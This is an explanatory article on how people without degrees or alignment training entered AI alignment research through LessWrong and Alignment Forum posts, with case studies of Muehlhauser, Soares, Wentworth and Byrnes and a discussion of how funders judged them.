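# How self-taught and uncredentialed researchers entered AI alignment through forum writing

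## The forums, the funders and the meaning of "uncredentialed"

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. From about 2011, a number of people without a degree, or without any training in machine learning, entered the field after writing about it on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Employers hired some of them and charitable funds paid others, largely because of what they had posted. This rarely happens in technical research, where people normally need a doctorate and journal papers first. It happened in alignment partly because the field was young and partly because of how the two websites worked.

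### A field without a degree course

In 2010 a student who wanted to work on alignment had almost nowhere to enrol. Computer science departments taught people to make learning systems perform better at given tasks. Only a handful of people, most of them outside those departments, worked on what a far more capable system might do with a badly specified goal. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005, studied this as one of several large-scale risks. The best-known organisation devoted to it was a Californian charity, the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Even the institute had put research second. Its executive director wrote in the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that for twelve years it had mostly built a movement, with LessWrong as one of its programmes, to gather supporters and "a pool of potential researchers".

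The field was still tiny four years later. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, MIRI had the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. With so few positions, nobody had settled what an applicant ought to know. Researchers call such a field preparadigmatic, meaning it has no agreed problems, methods or standards yet. A degree certifies that someone has mastered an agreed body of knowledge. Where no such body exists, a degree can still be evidence of mathematical ability or persistence, but it is much weaker evidence of fitness for the job.

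Learning the subject was hard for people with degrees too. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both websites, estimated that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from public material, if it was possible at all, because most of the knowledge passed in conversation among a few researchers. By 2020, by its account, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts gave many people a workable start. These estimates are rough, and they come from an appeal for donations to the websites, so Lightcone had an interest in showing progress. The appeal also quotes Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching material from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

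### LessWrong

LessWrong is a public, moderated forum about reasoning and AI risk where anyone may submit posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, founded it in 2009, starting from essays he had written for an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias. Recruitment was part of the purpose. *History of Less Wrong* recounts that Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required and kept looking for people to train. Activity fell in 2015 and 2016. *A Brief History of LessWrong* dates the recovery to 2017, when a team under Oliver Habryka took over, rewrote the software and gave the site its first full-time developers.

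Most LessWrong readers are not alignment researchers. In the *2022 Survey Results*, a small survey of the site's users, 36% of those who stated a profession worked in practical computing and 18% in AI, and a fifth of all respondents were students. Some readers do have jobs to offer. Lightcone Infrastructure claims that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone has a reason to put this strongly because it is asking for money, and even if the claim is true, a hiring manager may never read a particular newcomer's post.

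Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a karma score for both the text and its author. In its guide for new users, LessWrong advises people to vote up whatever they want to see more of. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. A vote's weight depends on the voter's karma. According to a help page by jimrandomh, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma, while a "strong" vote ranges from one point for a newcomer to 16 for a user with 500,000. Five users with 10,000 karma, whose strong votes are worth nine points each, can therefore lift a post by 45 points, as much as 45 newcomers casting ordinary votes. A high score usually means that established users wanted more of the same, but it does not mean that anyone checked a proof or reran an experiment.

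The comments are often better evidence than the score, because a funder can read the objections to a post and see whether the author answered them, even years later. The site's culture helps. According to LessWrong, one habit that sets it apart from other forums is that its users applaud people who admit a mistake.

### The Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment research, built on LessWrong's software by the same team. Its test version opened on 10 July 2018 and its official launch was on 29 October 2018, according to the wiki of the EA Forum (2020), a related site for the effective altruism movement. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which had existed since about 2015. In the launch announcement, its developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have worked on a journal or a conference, but that they now expected an online forum to provide faster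 and more comprehensive peer review. They intended it for the 50 to 100 people then working in the field, at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and a few university centres. These people became its members. Membership is selective, and members can post directly.

The link between the two sites matters most to outsiders. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anybody with an account can comment. Alignment Forum members can also promote a good LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum, where it collects a second karma score and its author can answer every comment on it. A promotion means that someone the field already trusts has picked out a stranger's work. This is more useful to a funder than general popularity, although the member has only judged the post worth colleagues' time and has not refereed it.

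The developers intended this as a way in. Their launch announcement spoke of giving "new potential researchers" the opportunity "to prove themselves", and three years later the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* advised beginners to read four introductory series and then write up their own thoughts on LessWrong for feedback. One reader commented under the FAQ that it was the first clear guidance they had found when they came across it in late 2021, so they started with the first series on the list, which turned out to be a confusing introduction. They did not realise at first that there was important material beyond the four series, something a supervisor would probably have told them within a week.

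Members' reading preferences also shaped who could get noticed. Before the launch, 34 users of the test version rated types of content on a five-point scale. Theoretical research of the kind MIRI did scored highest, at 4.4, while machine-learning research scored 4.2 and informal discussion of methods and background assumptions scored 4.1. A person at home with no computing budget could attempt the theoretical research and the informal discussion.

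### Employers and funders

A writer could turn posts into a living by getting a job, at first mainly at MIRI and later also at AI companies, or by becoming an independent researcher. Independent researchers work outside any employer or university and usually live on grants or savings. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was especially important to them. It was part of EA Funds, a grant-making organisation within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The LTFF made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until its closure was announced in 2026.

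Its fund managers, most of them part-time, judged the applications. Some applicants proposed research, and others asked for an upskilling grant, which is money to study or practise before producing any. The managers had limited time to decide whether to fund people they might never have met.

### Three kinds of missing credential

"Uncredentialed" describes people who lack the usual formal evidence for the work, and it lumps together applicants in very different positions.

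People with no degree have the most to prove, because they cannot point to an institution that can confirm they finished several years of assigned work. They also face barriers that good writing cannot remove. Doctoral programmes normally require a first degree, and so do many visas for skilled work.

Someone with only a first degree, perhaps in mathematics or computer science, has cleared those barriers but lacks research training. They have not spent years under a supervisor, defended a thesis or taken papers through peer review. An employer knows that they can learn from a course, but not whether they can find a problem worth solving.

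A physicist with a doctorate who moves into alignment research is self-taught in alignment and highly credentialed in general. The doctorate is good evidence of research ability, but not of knowing machine learning or understanding the alignment problem. A few careful posts can supply much of the missing evidence. A success story that omits the doctorate gives false hope to people who left university early.

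Of the 184 forum readers who answered the question on degrees in the *2022 Survey Results*, 32% had a master's, a professional degree or a doctorate, 41% had a bachelor's and 26% had less than a bachelor's, though some of this last group were presumably still studying for one. Advanced degrees are more common among readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog with an overlapping audience. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* puts the share with a graduate or professional degree at 51%, against 14% in a general survey of American adults. These surveys covered readers rather than researchers, and people who fill in surveys are not typical readers. Still, most of the people the forums could draw on probably had a degree of some kind, and probably far fewer had a background in AI.

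### Why a post can stand in for a degree

An employer cannot observe ability before hiring, and applicants know more about their own ability than the employer does. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence set out the standard account of how a degree can convey that information if earning it takes able people less effort than it takes others. Suppose the job is worth *B* to an applicant, and the effort of earning the degree is a burden of *c*₁ to an able person and *c*₂ to a less able one. If *c*₁ < *B* < *c*₂, only the able applicants find the degree worthwhile. The employer can then use it to identify them, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

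A long technical post can meet the same condition. Someone who understands a problem might write a good one in a few weeks, while someone who doesn't could work for months and still have commenters find serious flaws in it. Posts meet this condition less well now that language models let anyone produce fluent prose, so readers can infer little from polish and have to judge the argument.

Posts also let anyone judge a researcher's work directly, without relying on a university's assessment. But funders who cannot follow the mathematics will fall back on other people's judgments, such as karma, promotion to the Alignment Forum or a friendly comment from a known researcher. Grant-makers use the word "legibility" for how easily they can see, from the available evidence, that a person understands the problem and can do the work. Forum writing made some people legible who had nothing on their CVs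 to recommend them, but mainly to funders and employers who already read the forums.

A good post is fair evidence of understanding, because it is hard to explain a problem clearly without understanding it. It can also be evidence of originality, since posts are dated and readers can compare them with earlier work. The replies are evidence of how the author takes criticism, which grades don't measure.

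Other qualities are hard to judge from forum posts. Readers of a finished essay can't tell whether the author spent three weeks or two years on it, or would keep at a dull task after losing interest. Most posts have a single author and so reveal little about working in a team. Experimental skill is also hard to infer from an argument in prose. Authors who publish code and results go some way towards showing it, but people mostly learn and demonstrate how to manage a large training run on shared machines inside an organisation. Forum posts also don't help identify capable people who dislike writing in public.

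This way into research raises three concerns. Forum voters and commenters may miss errors that a referee or supervisor would have caught. A person who works alone may go for months without a colleague to say that a line of research is leading nowhere. A short grant can also end, or a fund can close, before the work has led to anything another employer would recognise.

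## Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares: hired by MIRI after writing on LessWrong

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser went from popular LessWrong author to head of the Singularity Institute in under a year. Nate Soares took over the same job in 2015, about two years after he became convinced through LessWrong that AI was the problem to work on. Both men wrote publicly about their careers at the time, and the institute explained why it chose them, so readers can check how much their writing helped them get the job.

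### Muehlhauser: posts, then volunteer work, then a job

Muehlhauser studied psychology at university but, as he told an interviewer for MIRI (2011), quickly found that he learned better and faster on his own. He had no degree. Introducing *Luke Muehlhauser on Singularity 1on1*, a video interview that a blog reposted in 2015, the host mentioned this and said he and Muehlhauser had discussed it as a criticism.

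Muehlhauser grew up an enthusiastic evangelical Christian and lost his faith after reading about the historical Jesus, science and philosophy. Disturbed that he had been so confident and so wrong, he began to study how people come to hold false beliefs. He kept a blog, interviewed philosophers and scientists for a podcast, and wrote dozens of articles for LessWrong on rationality and on metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether moral facts exist. According to his interviewer, he came to MIRI's attention by gaining over 10,000 karma points very quickly.

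Some of this work was summarizing academic research for people who had not read it. By his account, Muehlhauser's first contribution to the institute's own subject was a summary of recent findings in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains assign value to choices. He wrote it because other researchers in the institute's field did not know the material. The findings suggested that the brain records the expected value of an action as an amount, not just a rank. Muehlhauser thought this mattered because Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in economics about combining people's preferences, applies to rankings. The summary was useful and well suited to someone who read widely and wrote clearly, though it was not a new result.

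In March 2011, before he had any position at the institute, he posted advice on how it could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He argued that journal papers would impress donors, make the institute more credible, save it from answering the same questions repeatedly and help other researchers to contribute. In April he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the institute was based, and soon posted the opposite case, arguing that more people read good blog posts than journals and that journals took between four months and two years to publish anything. He described this change himself in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011). It shows that he was willing to change his mind in public, although he may also have just been fitting in, since he adopted his hosts' opinion within weeks of arriving.

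Muehlhauser's popularity on the forum did not lead straight to a job offer. He assumed that he "wasn't special enough" to apply even for an unpaid visiting fellowship, until Louie Helm, a former visiting fellow, talked him into it over Skype. Once in Berkeley, he helped to organise and teach a one-week rationality camp for over 20 people, taught at a longer one, wrote an introductory guide to the institute's concerns and continued to post on LessWrong. He also led the writing of the institute's first strategic plan, which took him more than 100 hours and involved meeting every staff member.

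The board hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow on 1 September 2011. He told MIRI's interviewer that the institute never hired anyone who had not first done "quite a bit of volunteer work", and that the board hired him and Helm because both had produced a lot of value as volunteers. Two months after he was hired, the institute needed someone to run it because its president, Michael Vassar, was starting a medical company, and the board chose Muehlhauser. By his own count, he went from first contact to executive director within nine months.

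Muehlhauser's standing on LessWrong may also have helped with fundraising. The institute had just raised $250,000 in a summer appeal, with no donor giving more than $25,000 and more than 40 giving at least $1,000. Muehlhauser called the LessWrong community an indispensable source of people and funds. Some donors had probably read and upvoted his posts, which made him a less risky choice than an unknown manager. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors over the following years.

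### What his readers doubted

Within hours of his appointment, Muehlhauser invited questions on LessWrong in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute*. One of the most popular came from a user who claimed that essentially no academics believed the institute was producing high-quality research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he believed it was, and another commenter listed several philosophers who had found the institute's work useful. A different user pointed out that years of effort on LessWrong had not yet given the institute a full-time researcher on "Friendly AI", the institute's name at the time for alignment.

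A commenter familiar with the institute's plans replied that he saw growing interest from talented people in mathematics and computer science, some of them already in doctoral programmes, but that they had no core research team to join. He thought the institute could assemble one with enough money, and proposed identifying suitable people by doctorates from top programmes or exceptional results in mathematics competitions. So even on LessWrong, a supporter of the institute used conventional credentials to describe who should do the hardest technical work.

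Muehlhauser did not claim to fill that gap. When a reader of the video Q&A complained that there was little evidence of problems getting solved, he agreed that the institute had to publish more. He listed papers he was writing to summarise the current state of research, and conceded that only one of them might count as significant progress. He saw them as groundwork for other people's research. His posts had been good evidence that he could do this kind of work, though they offered much less evidence about whether he could prove a theorem, which the institute did not need him to do.

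### Soares: a reading list, a workshop and an offer

According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI shifted effort from public outreach to mathematical research in 2013. By 2014 it was looking for a different sort of person, and Soares was one of the first people it hired for the new programme.

Soares had stronger formal qualifications than Muehlhauser. In *On saving the world*, an essay on LessWrong, he recalled going to college in Washington, D.C., to study political science, with computer science as a fallback for earning a living. He soon switched from political science to economics. He tried three technology start-ups, two of which failed, and became a software engineer at Google. The essay mentions no graduate study, and he had decided against pursuing mathematics because he thought charisma and political connections would be more useful for changing the world. He lacked research training and did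 not know much of the mathematics that MIRI used.

Soares read LessWrong before he wrote for it. Since he was fourteen he had been trying to design better systems of government, and he was building a website to teach clear thinking to the people he hoped to convince. While researching it he kept finding essays by Yudkowsky that made the same points better. He read the rest, including the argument that machines more intelligent than people could be catastrophic, and concluded that he had spent nearly a decade on the wrong problem. Wary of jumping to the next big cause he met, he spent months rechecking the reasoning. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI.

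To learn the mathematics, Soares then worked through MIRI's published list of courses and textbooks for would-be researchers. He did this while working at Google, and posted reviews of the books on LessWrong as he finished them. He also wrote about how to learn difficult material alone, then wrote a series on how he had managed to study so much, which ended with the essay about his motives. He later copied these posts, including *On saving the world*, to his own blog, where he disowned one about deliberately using irrational beliefs as the work of a less skilled thinker.

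A textbook review is modest evidence of ability, but it is easy to check. Someone who knows the book can tell whether the reviewer understood it, and a series of dated reviews shows how fast he is learning and whether he keeps going. An ambitious essay about the future of AI gives a reader much less to test. After years of trying to persuade people of unfamiliar ideas, Soares was relieved to have a task on which he could measure his progress. The reviews could not show whether he would come up with anything new after he finished the reading list.

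MIRI tested that in person at its research workshops. Soares attended one in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards, as he recalled in *Introductions* (2015). In its hiring notice of March 2014, MIRI wrote that he had worked through much of the course list in time for the workshop, and had shown there that he could contribute to the research in several ways, "including writing". The notice did not mention his LessWrong posts. The other full-time researcher in the notice, Benja Fallenstein, had attended four workshops and contributed to several new results. Muehlhauser introduced the two as workshop participants when he announced the news at a party, according to the text of his talk in *One medical expansion of MIRI*. MIRI advised others who wanted to join to apply for a workshop.

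By his own count, Soares wrote a dozen papers in a little over a year, half of them as primary author. Six of the dozen set out MIRI's technical research agenda. The count doesn't measure quality, but it would be respectable for someone with a doctorate. He also compiled a guide for students who wanted to enter the field. When Muehlhauser left, the board unanimously backed Soares as the new executive director, and Soares started on 1 June 2015. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) cited Soares's commitment to the mission, technical ability, clear communication and speed in learning new skills, among other reasons. Soares's book reviews had already shown some evidence of the last two.

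### How much the writing explains

Writing mattered more for Muehlhauser. It brought him to the institute's attention, made up a large part of his volunteer work, and resembled the job he was first hired to do. Without it, the institute would have had little reason to consider a man with no degree and no research record. But his posts could not have shown that he would be good at running an organisation, so the board had to judge that from his months as a volunteer and then a researcher, when he helped organise a camp and led work on the strategic plan.

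Reading LessWrong more clearly mattered for Soares than posting there did. He might never have heard of MIRI's work without Yudkowsky's essays. His book reviews probably made him known to people at MIRI before they met him, and writing a review is a good way to test whether one has understood a book. But a reader who learned the same mathematics and never posted could have applied to the same workshop and performed just as well.

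In both cases MIRI also assessed the candidate in person at length, a sensible precaution with people who lack the usual credentials. This made the route less open than it appeared. Anybody could post on LessWrong for free, but Muehlhauser had to move to one of the most expensive regions in the United States and work there unpaid, and Soares had a Google salary while he studied. A talented writer with children to support, or without the right to work in America, would have found either path much harder. These two successes also don't show how many other people volunteered or worked through the reading list and were not hired, and MIRI did not publish that number.

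Agreement with the institute may also have acted as a filter. Both men had accepted its central claims before it hired them, and the board counted Soares's commitment to the mission in his favour, as any charity would. But in a field without settled standards, this meant that the people best placed to find a flaw in the institute's reasoning were the least likely to apply for a job there.

### Was MIRI unusually willing?

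Yudkowsky, one of the institute's four research fellows in 2011, was self-taught, so it would have been awkward for the institute to insist on a degree. Muehlhauser told potential recruits in the video Q&A that they did not need a doctorate, and that the institute did not care whether they worked "at Princeton or at Brown Community College". He said the institute wanted hard problems solved quickly and nobody there was trying to get tenure.

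Yudkowsky's example must have made this attitude easier to adopt, but the institute also had few alternatives. In 2011 it supported eight full-time staff on $368,000 a year, an average of $46,000 each, and according to its critics, it had almost no standing among academics. Established researchers therefore had little reason to join, and the institute would have had to look for talented people others had overlooked, whatever its founder's education.

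The institute was selective. Muehlhauser said in 2011 that when programmers offered to help with its theory, it told them it needed mathematicians and asked whether they were brilliant at maths. MIRI (2017) announced two hires who fit this description better than Muehlhauser did, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff. Both came from Google. Eisenstat had studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, where he did research in mathematical logic, and had already worked with MIRI on decision theory.

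MIRI also had very few jobs, so most people who taught themselves from its reading list were unlikely to be hired there. When Soares answered questions on the EA Forum in June 2015, in *I am Nate Soares AMA*, MIRI had three people on its research team and expected a fourth in August. He said that the constraint was talent rather than money, and that MIRI might hire "a handful" of researchers by the end of the year, after four or five more workshops that summer.

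### After 2015

Muehlhauser left MIRI for a research position at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. By then he had run a research institute for more than three years, so a new employer could judge him on much more than his LessWrong karma.

Soares stayed at MIRI, and Longterm Wiki's copy of its staff page, stored in April 2026, lists him as president, with Malo Bourgon as chief executive and Yudkowsky as co-founder. MIRI has moved away from technical research towards policy and public communication. Soares had already stressed policy in 2015, when he named policy work and international coordination, in another of his EA Forum answers, as the most neglected ways of reducing the risk of human extinction, because even a good technical solution might not get used during an arms race. Scene Wiki's *Nate Soares* records that in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training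 AI systems larger than GPT-4. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience that argues against building superhuman AI.

This makes Soares's path to MIRI hard to repeat. Someone who spends six months studying logic textbooks and posting careful reviews is no longer preparing for MIRI's main work. Clear writing is still valuable there, but an advocate has to convince legislators and the public, and high karma on LessWrong is weak evidence that someone can do that. Self-taught people who want to do technical research now have to convince a different employer or find a funder who will pay them as individuals.

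## John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes: full-time grants won with forum posts

John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes both wrote about alignment on LessWrong in their spare time before funders paid them as individuals to work on it. Wentworth left a job in data science about a year before his first grant. Byrnes, a physicist with a doctorate, kept his job for two years until he had a grant.

Wentworth drew on his experience to write the guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). LessWrong's moderators featured it, and Byrnes commented with an account of his own, much more cautious start.

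### Wentworth: from data science to grants

At 29, Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year from research on problems he chose himself. He published most of this research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A grant application took him about a day, and he usually got an answer in about a month. He had received several grants from the LTFF and knew some of the grantmakers, but he warned readers that his advice was speculative and that nobody at the fund had endorsed it.

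Wentworth never went to graduate school, though he said his undergraduate courses had closely resembled a doctoral programme. He expected most people to need graduate-level knowledge for the work, with or without the degree. In the comments, a seventh-year doctoral student warned others not to end up like him, with a thesis unlikely to be useful for alignment. Wentworth agreed that finishing a doctorate did not help much. He joked that dropping out of one was among the field's most widely recognised credentials, because dropouts had the technical background and had shown initiative.

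By the time he quit his job in late 2018, Wentworth had written a fair amount on LessWrong and studied some problems about agency, or what it takes for a system to have goals and act on them. He tried several things over the next year before settling on alignment, and got his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with the same background who knew from the start what they wanted could get a grant in a few months. They would still need savings or another income until it came.

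Wentworth hoped his guide would attract postgraduates and adjunct professors who had read Yudkowsky's essays years earlier, rather than people without degrees. He thought the field had recruited too many undergraduates, who had not had time to build up broad technical knowledge. The path he described did not require a doctorate, but it still required years of mathematics and science. He told the postgraduates and adjuncts that they could probably earn more as independent alignment researchers than at a university.

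### Three ways to convince a fund manager

The most useful part of the guide is a rough model of how the LTFF judged applicants. Wentworth had it from Oliver Habryka, who was a fund manager there as well as the head of the team behind LessWrong. To get a grant for alignment research, Wentworth wrote, an applicant usually needed one of three things:

- an application that by itself made clear that the applicant understood the alignment problem and had a genuine research strategy
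- a reference from someone the fund managers knew and trusted, which meant somebody already in alignment research
- public writing online that showed the same understanding and strategy, typically LessWrong posts and comments

Wentworth told newcomers to expect to rely on public writing, because they were unlikely to know anyone who could give them a trusted reference and applications rarely succeeded on their own. Too many people wrote to the LTFF as if to an academic committee. Habryka wished they would write as if emailing him about their plans. Even those who understood the problem often struggled to explain an unfamiliar plan clearly.

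A forum post gave them more room to explain their ideas and more chances to get the explanation right. Readers could point out what they had not understood, and the author could try again before any money was at stake. Wentworth needed only a day for an application because he had already done most of the explaining in public. Over time, posting could also make the other two ways easier, because authors learned to explain themselves and met people who might vouch for them. Wentworth warned that making these contacts took a long time, especially outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

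This system took little of the part-time fund managers' time and, unlike references, was open to strangers. But it favoured people whose interests and style suited LessWrong. One commenter, a 50-year-old independent researcher who had never read Yudkowsky's essays and did not plan to, told newcomers that they could see the forum as a big tent that welcomed every new idea or, equally, as a hang-out for researchers who preferred certain problems and certain ways of working on them. He warned that good ideas might get little response there. An applicant in that position would have no praise from readers to show a fund manager.

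### What to put in a post

Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was not knowing what the main obstacles to alignment were, or how their own work would help remove them. He recommended starting from two questions associated with Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who asked chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were and, some time later, why they were not working on them. Wentworth suggested that applicants ask themselves what the most important problems in alignment are, and how they are going to solve them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer both clearly got funded, though he had no figures.

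Wentworth wrote that a good post explains the research strategy and the reasoning that led to it. It should say which problems are central and why, what success would look like, and how others might use the results. Theorists should sketch an experiment that could test their ideas, and experimenters should sketch the theory behind theirs. Wentworth asked for examples five times in one paragraph and wanted them before the general explanation. He warned that even readers with a lot of technical training often skip dense mathematical sections.

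He advised people to use whatever knowledge they had that was rare in the field, so that they would not repeat what others had tried. He himself drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. An idea that needed only programming, some machine learning and a habit of reading the same blogs as everyone else was probably not new. He also suggested writing to experienced researchers for feedback, because they ignored most posts that did not look promising, and an author could learn little from their silence.

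A reader with a bachelor's degree in AI and about three years of savings asked how quickly he could find out whether he was suited to the work. He was considering trying it for eight weeks, writing up his results and then applying. Wentworth thought 12 to 16 weeks was more realistic. He also advised the reader to worry more about writing up his process than his results, because that would make a fund manager less likely to reject him by mistake.

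This advice makes sense for someone who has no results yet. It also means that a first grant depended heavily on how well the applicant explained a plan. LessWrong users who later reviewed the guide mostly praised it, and one had sent it to several people interested in the work. Another wanted to hear from someone who had become an independent researcher by following it, or from a grant-maker who had seen it help. Without such reports, the best evidence for the advice is that it worked for Wentworth.

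### Does a young field suit people who work alone?

Wentworth had a more general argument for independence. He thought alignment researchers lacked even the right concepts for describing the problem, so finding those concepts was a central part of the job. Employees and doctoral students usually work within a senior colleague's approach, but Wentworth was fairly sure the existing approaches were not enough. He wanted people who could form their own view of the whole problem and were free to act on it.

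He admitted that this freedom had a drawback. He quoted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who said that before Newton, writers on light could take no common beliefs for granted and each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. He thought alignment researchers were in the same position and would have to spend a lot of time explaining their assumptions to each other. LessWrong's developers had built the current site largely for discussions of this kind.

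The argument is a good reason to fund several approaches, but a weaker reason to let people pursue them without supervision, because the same lack of standards makes bad work hard to spot. Wentworth told the reader who had three years of savings that everybody in the field disagreed about the quality of research. He had recently compared views with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved any money. At the time, funders had enough money to back a project if it would be valuable on some plausible view of alignment, even a view they thought was probably wrong.

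That is a reasonable way to choose a first grant, but it tests only the plan. When a researcher returns for another grant, a funder who still doesn't know which view of alignment is right will find it hard to tell slow progress from none. Researchers still disagree about which view is right. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes wrote that practically everyone in the field, himself included, thinks that many of the others are working on projects that would make things worse if they succeeded.

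Another commenter thought researchers should try to end this confusion. He feared that people could spend too long on research agendas without getting much done, and wanted them to solve concrete technical problems so that ordinary academics could join in. Wentworth's own research can be partly checked even without agreed standards, because researchers can agree on what a theorem proves even if they disagree about whether it matters for alignment.

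### Natural abstractions, and who checked them

Wentworth's best-known idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a short summary of something complicated that keeps the information needed for prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post arguing against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that many different kinds of mind should converge on the same abstractions. Wentworth's standard example, which he used again in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their speeds, so soon the only useful facts are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien or a superintelligent machine would have to rely on the same three. If concepts such as "tree", or the things people value, are natural in the same way, researchers might be able to find them inside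 an AI and direct the AI towards them.

Nate Soares, who had hoped for something similar while working at MIRI, tried to follow the mathematics. He questioned Wentworth online and throughout a journey that airline delays stretched to about 36 hours. He found that one of the main theorems held only for an infinite number of variables, so it wasn't useful for reasoning about windows, his example, because there are only finitely many of them. Soares liked Wentworth's intuitions and thought someone might be able to repair the theorem, but he considered the technical results oversold. He left his review unfinished for about a year before publishing it.

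Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner went further in *Natural Abstractions*, a long post that separated the main claims, formally proved several results and criticised the research so far. They also objected to the reliance on infinite limits and worried that there had been no major experiment more than three years after the work began. Wentworth accepted the point about infinite limits and said he had already spent a couple of months on it. He conceded that he had overstated one claim, but defended his informal style. He thought that making an idea precise too early could fix the wrong definition in place, and that academics spent too much effort making their work easy to defend.

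The forum eventually provided something like public peer review, but it took years and depended on several capable people volunteering a lot of time for a well-known author. A newcomer with an equally flawed theorem could have won a grant with a plausible plan and never found anyone willing to work through the proof.

Wentworth's later version uses what he calls natural latents. Suppose that two models make the same predictions about some observations *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ but use different internal variables, or latents. A variable Λ in one model is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

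1. Once the value of Λ is fixed, the observations give no further information about each other.
2. An observer can still estimate Λ accurately after losing any one of the observations.

The temperature of a gas meets both conditions if the observations come from regions that are far apart. If a variable Λ′ in the other model also meets the first condition, then Λ is a function of Λ′, so the temperature can be calculated from Λ′. If Λ′ meets the second condition, then Λ′ is a function of Λ and can be calculated from the temperature. The result holds approximately when the conditions do. It gives a way to translate between two minds' concepts, provided that the second mind has a suitable variable, which an AI that stored its predictions in an enormous lookup table might not.

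Wentworth explained this result to Habryka in *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a dialogue they published while Habryka was judging one of Wentworth's later applications to the LTFF. Habryka liked much of Wentworth's earlier work, but felt that he had not written enough about his current direction for the fund to evaluate it. Habryka tested the theory by supposing that someone carved a social security number into two oak trees. An observer could lose either tree and still recover the number, yet nobody would call the number part of what makes an oak an oak. Wentworth replied that the condition should normally allow for the loss of more than one tree, and that if someone carved the number into enough oaks, it would become part of the natural concept.

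Few grant-makers question an applicant's mathematics this closely, and even fewer do so publicly. The exchange also shows that a good reputation and years of posts had not made Wentworth's current work clear to a fund manager who knew the forum as well as anyone. Wentworth told Habryka that almost nobody had usefully built on his technical work, and that fewer than six people had found technical problems in it. Habryka thought six was a decent number. But Wentworth was considering building simple software products with the theory, because he expected to learn more from whether they worked than from other people's comments.

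By the end of 2025 he still saw natural latents as a "major foothold" and arguably the only rigorous one, but he had begun looking for the next. The theory describes which information matters at a distance, but it explains much less about how a mind represents that information or what laws connect high-level quantities. One reader of *The Plan* saw little progress given how close to success Wentworth had said he was, and accused him of building a general theory on a few examples. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of the field, estimated that between one and ten people worked on the subject full-time. The broad idea has supporters elsewhere. The review listed as related work *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argues that capable AI systems are converging on a shared model of reality.

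### Byrnes: alignment as a hobby

Byrnes had stronger credentials than Wentworth. According to his Foresight Institute speaker biography, *Steven Byrnes*, he has a doctorate in physics from the University of California, Berkeley, and worked as a physicist in universities and industry. But he had no background in alignment and had to teach himself neuroscience for the problem he eventually chose. He said he had started without great qualifications, knowledge of the field or much time.

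In March 2019 Byrnes had just finished a long and intense internet hobby and decided that AI alignment would be his fourth. He had a full-time job and children. Wentworth's guide was for people who wanted to make a major contribution, but Byrnes aimed only at minor ones. He hoped to eventually know enough to write helpful comments on other people's posts.

He began with a short talk explaining the field to beginners, because he found it easier to study a subject when he had to do something with it. He gave the talk once, and tried and failed to give it to a second audience. Then he blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He moved on to different ideas and wrote about them in his free time for about a year before asking anyone for money.

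He started looking for full-time funding around June 2020. He did not want to move to another city, which ruled out a job at an alignment organisation. The LTFF rejected him but told him exactly what he would need before reapplying. He had little time to work on this, and progress was slow. Meanwhile, people passed his rejected application around, and a few months later he had an offer from another source.

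Byrnes writes in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* that Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery funded his grant. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and the winner of a random draw decides where the money goes. The grant ran from March 2021 to August 2022. The Astera Institute, a Californian non-profit, then hired him without requiring him to move. In a later talk, he said he lived in the Boston area and worked remotely for the institute, which was based in Berkeley. He was still a research fellow there in 2026.

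Byrnes had a doctorate and a year of public writing, and the LTFF still turned him down, though another funder soon chose to support his work. That support depended partly on people sharing his application after the LTFF had rejected it, which an applicant cannot plan for. Public writing improved an applicant's chances but did not guarantee a grant. Wentworth added Byrnes's story to his guide as evidence that people could succeed without starting from a grand answer to Hamming's questions.

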